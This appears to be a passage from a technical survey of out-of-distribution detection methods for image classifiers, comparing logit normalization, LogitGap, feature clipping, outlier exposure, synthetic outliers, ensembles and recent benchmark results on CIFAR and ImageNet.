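Confidence did better on far data than on near data in all three papers, by 4 to 9 points. Energy was excellent on far data in one paper and close to random guessing in another. Both papers used the same OOD datasets, so the difference probably comes from the classifiers. This fits the earlier point that training doesn't determine how large a classifier's logits should be. It also makes energy risky to use on a classifier without first testing it on that classifier.

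The labels "near" and "far" also depend on how one measures distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, grouped datasets by their distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. SVHN was "mid" relative to CIFAR-10, while Textures and a dataset of scenes were "far". They found that the features a classifier has learned largely determine which score works. Scores computed from softmax probabilities were best at finding ID images that the classifier had mislabelled. For convolutional networks under stronger shifts, scores that use the geometry of the features did better.

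### Limiting logits and activations

Some remedies prevent extreme values inside the network. Logit normalization rescales each input's logits to a fixed length during training:

new logits = *z* / (*T* ‖*z*‖)

where ‖*z*‖ is the length of the logit vector and *T* is a constant. With ten classes, the largest possible gap between the top logit and the others is then about 1.05/*T*. If *T* is 0.2, the confidence computed from the rescaled logits can't exceed 0.956, however far the input is from the training data. If *T* is 1, it can't exceed 0.242, which is too low to fit clearly labelled images.

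Logit normalization addresses the kind of extrapolation in which logits grow without limit. It doesn't help with feature overlap, because an airplane with the same features as a cat gets the same logits as the cat, both before and after rescaling. If the detector also uses the rescaled logits, it loses information about their original size. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) become identical. That size can help identify unfamiliar images, which often produce weaker features and therefore smaller logits.

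Generative cross-entropy, the loss in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table, limits confidence indirectly. It divides the probability of an image's correct label by the sum of the probabilities that the network gives that label across the training batch, so raising the probability of "cat" for every image does not lower the loss. Compared with cross-entropy, it raised the AUROC by 6.2 points on SVHN and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, and each pass through the training data took only 0.3% longer. Zhan and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs do not easily stand out from the rest of the batch, but the loss acts only during training, when the batches contain no OOD images. The much simpler Brier loss, which penalizes squared errors in the probabilities, produced most of the gain without comparing images in a batch.

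Another option is to read the logits differently. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the others:

LogitGap = Σⱼ (*z*_max − *z*ⱼ) / (*K* − 1)

where the sum runs over the other *K* − 1 classes. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, and adding 6 to all of them changes nothing, so LogitGap avoids the main weakness of energy. A refined version uses only the top few logits, because those of the least likely classes are mostly noise.

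The paper proves that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than softmax confidence, but only if the softmax divides the logits by a temperature above 2(*K* − 1). For ImageNet-1k, the temperature must exceed 1,998, whereas ordinary confidence uses 1. At very high temperatures, softmax confidence ranks inputs in almost the same order as LogitGap, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer LogitGap to ordinary confidence. Since LogitGap leaves the classifier unchanged, it can't distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs with the same logits.

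Clipping acts one step earlier, by capping the values of features. Suppose a feature rarely exceeds 3 on ID images but reaches 10 on an OOD image, and its weight for the class "truck" is 1. Capping the feature at 3 lowers the OOD image's truck logit by 7 and leaves most ID images unaffected. Clipping helps with extrapolation in feature space only when it involves unusually large activations. ReAct, the best-known method of this kind, needs no retraining, but the user has to choose the cap, and a low cap also distorts the features of ID images.

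*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports ReAct's results on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The AUROC averaged about 0.93 on the far-OOD datasets, but was 0.73 on SSB-hard and 0.82 on NINCO, which are near-OOD. With the smaller MobileNet-V2, the AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.62. Near-OOD images presumably activate familiar features at ordinary levels, so ReAct has few unusually high activations to clip.

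Detectors that measure how unusual an input's features are have worked better than those that clip unusual features. Rozumnyi and colleagues applied 21 detectors to EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and compared their FPR@95 on 15 OOD test sets. Clipping had the lowest FPR@95 on one test set. On the other 14, the best detector compared the input's features with those of the training images, sometimes using the logits as well. Li and colleagues had found that combining features and logits helped on Textures but gave no consistent advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist, so the choice of combination matters.

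### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure gives the classifier a second set of images during training and rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes on those images. If *p* is the density of the ID data, *q* the density of the outliers and α the weight of the extra term, the ideal result is

probability of class *k* = (*p*(*x*) *p*(*k*|*x*) + α *q*(*x*) / *K*) / (*p*(*x*) + α *q*(*x*))

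where *p*(*k*|*x*) is the correct probability for an ID input and *K* is the number of classes. This is the mixture formula from Meinke and Hein, with an assumed OOD share of α/(1 + α). Take an input whose density is nine times higher among the outliers than among the ID data. With ten classes and α = 0.5, a confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.26. Outlier exposure can therefore correct overconfidence even where the two distributions overlap, which the methods that limit logits or activations can't do. It can also teach the network features that distinguish the outliers and change how it extrapolates to similar images. All of this depends on the real OOD inputs resembling the outliers.

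In Tang and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence from 84% to 56% on SVHN, but only from 86% to 81% on CIFAR-100. The classifier's test error rose from 5.8% to 6.8%. Li and colleagues also used outlier exposure to train a ResNet-18, but with a different set of outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the natural images in the outlier set.

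Outlier exposure did the most harm under covariate shift, when familiar classes look different. Li and colleagues tested the classifier on other collections of CIFAR-10's classes and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, and found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10%. This can happen even though the ideal formula adds the same amount to every class, which doesn't change which class ranks highest. Accuracy should hold wherever ID data is common, but a foggy photograph of a truck may have almost no density under the training distribution. The network then gives all ten classes similar probabilities, and small errors determine which ranks highest.

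A classifier can also be trained to put outliers in an extra "none of these" class, whose probability serves as the OOD score. This avoids forcing the outliers into equal probabilities for the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class addresses feature overlap and extrapolation only near the outliers included in training.

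Models that match images with text can use names instead of example images. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names after they removed duplicates and ImageNet's own classes. The detector divides an image's total match with the ImageNet names by its total match with both lists. On their 655 unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet, this reduced SigLIP2's FPR@95 from 71.8% to 51.3%. A list of 5,000 general dictionary words, chosen to be unlike the ImageNet classes, only reduced it to 68.9%. The correct names had reduced it to 6.0%, so most of the remaining error comes from gaps in the list of names. The method requires such a list and a model that can process text.

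### Synthetic outliers from optimal transport

A user who has no suitable outliers can generate them. Tang and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, to create images that mix features of different training images:

1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses each training image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image.
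2. Find the cheapest way to move a uniform distribution onto the codes of the training images. This divides the space into cells, one for each training image.
3. Select the 10% of boundaries between neighbouring cells where the direction of the code changes most sharply.
4. Blend the codes on either side of these boundaries and decode the results into images.
5. Train the classifier on batches that are half real images and half synthetic ones, rewarding even probabilities on the synthetic half.

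An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 91% on these synthetic images, although they often mix features of several classes. The method therefore targets overconfidence close to the training data, which may come from extrapolation or from estimation error in sparse regions. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
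|---|---|---|---|
| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Mean confidence on SVHN | 84.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% |

The reduction on SVHN is remarkable because 10% is the lowest possible confidence with ten classes. At the usual threshold, the detector accepted only 1.2% of SVHN images but 63.4% of CIFAR-100 images. One possible reason is that autoencoders tend to produce smooth images, so the classifier may learn to give low confidence to smooth images in general, including SVHN's house numbers. If so, it might also give low confidence to blurred photographs of objects it was trained to recognize.

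Tang and colleagues write that their method works "without sacrificing ID accuracy", but they report higher test error on all six training datasets, including a rise from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 classifier's average confidence on CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 56% to 62%. The method's gains were large on small images, but on ImageNet, FPR@95 improved by at most 3.6 points on any OOD dataset and became slightly worse on Textures.

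### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble trains several networks and checks whether they agree. Bayesian methods do something similar with a distribution over the weights of one network. Both can split the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement

If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99, their averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so their disagreement accounts for the other 0.637.

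An ensemble addresses extrapolation and estimation error, provided that its networks make different mistakes. It doesn't help if all the networks discard the features that distinguish an airplane from a cat, or if P and Q overlap and every network is right about P. Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as ID data accumulates, although OOD inputs do not become less common. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian linear layer to ResNet-18 features, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As the training set grew, OOD detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier.

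The experiment is a special case, because enough ID data determines the weights of a linear layer and therefore its predictions everywhere. More flexible networks can agree on every image inside the support and still disagree outside it, and no amount of ID data would show which is right. The variation between seeds in the SVHN results above suggests that this happens in practice. An ensemble could benefit from this disagreement however large the training set was, but its networks may still agree on a given OOD input.

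Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less compute: it runs one network many times with random units switched off. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that its usefulness depends on the number of classes. They also describe an earlier benchmark of four biomedical imaging datasets. Confidence with Monte Carlo dropout did best on average in that benchmark, but no advanced method consistently beat plain softmax confidence.

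### The strongest detectors of 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L are far better than the averages that Li and colleagues reported for confidence. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 that any of the 21 detectors reached on each test set:

| OOD test set | Lowest FPR@95 | AUROC of the best detector by that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned samples from 11 older test sets | 12.2% | 0.974 |
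| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These results show that large errors on the standard benchmarks are avoidable, which weakens the broader version of Li and colleagues' criticism. But they don't support using confidence to detect OOD inputs, since the detectors in the second column all measured features. The results also somewhat overstate how well detectors would perform in practice, because choosing the best of 21 for each test set requires labelled OOD data.

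Pretraining helps explain the result on ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, before it was trained on ImageNet-1k, so it had probably learned to recognize many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues had already found, among 54 classifiers, that models with this pretraining detected ImageNet-OOD much better than similar models without it, even though their accuracy on ImageNet-1k was almost the same. In effect, the pretraining supplies some of the information about Q that ordinary ID training lacks.

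A more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, using 21 detectors. As ID accuracy increased, average OOD detection first improved and then declined. Even very large models did poorly on the hardest test, the unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet. The best result from any supervised model was an FPR@95 of 64.4%, using features from DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. EVA02-L did almost as well, at 65.0%, with about a twentieth as many parameters.
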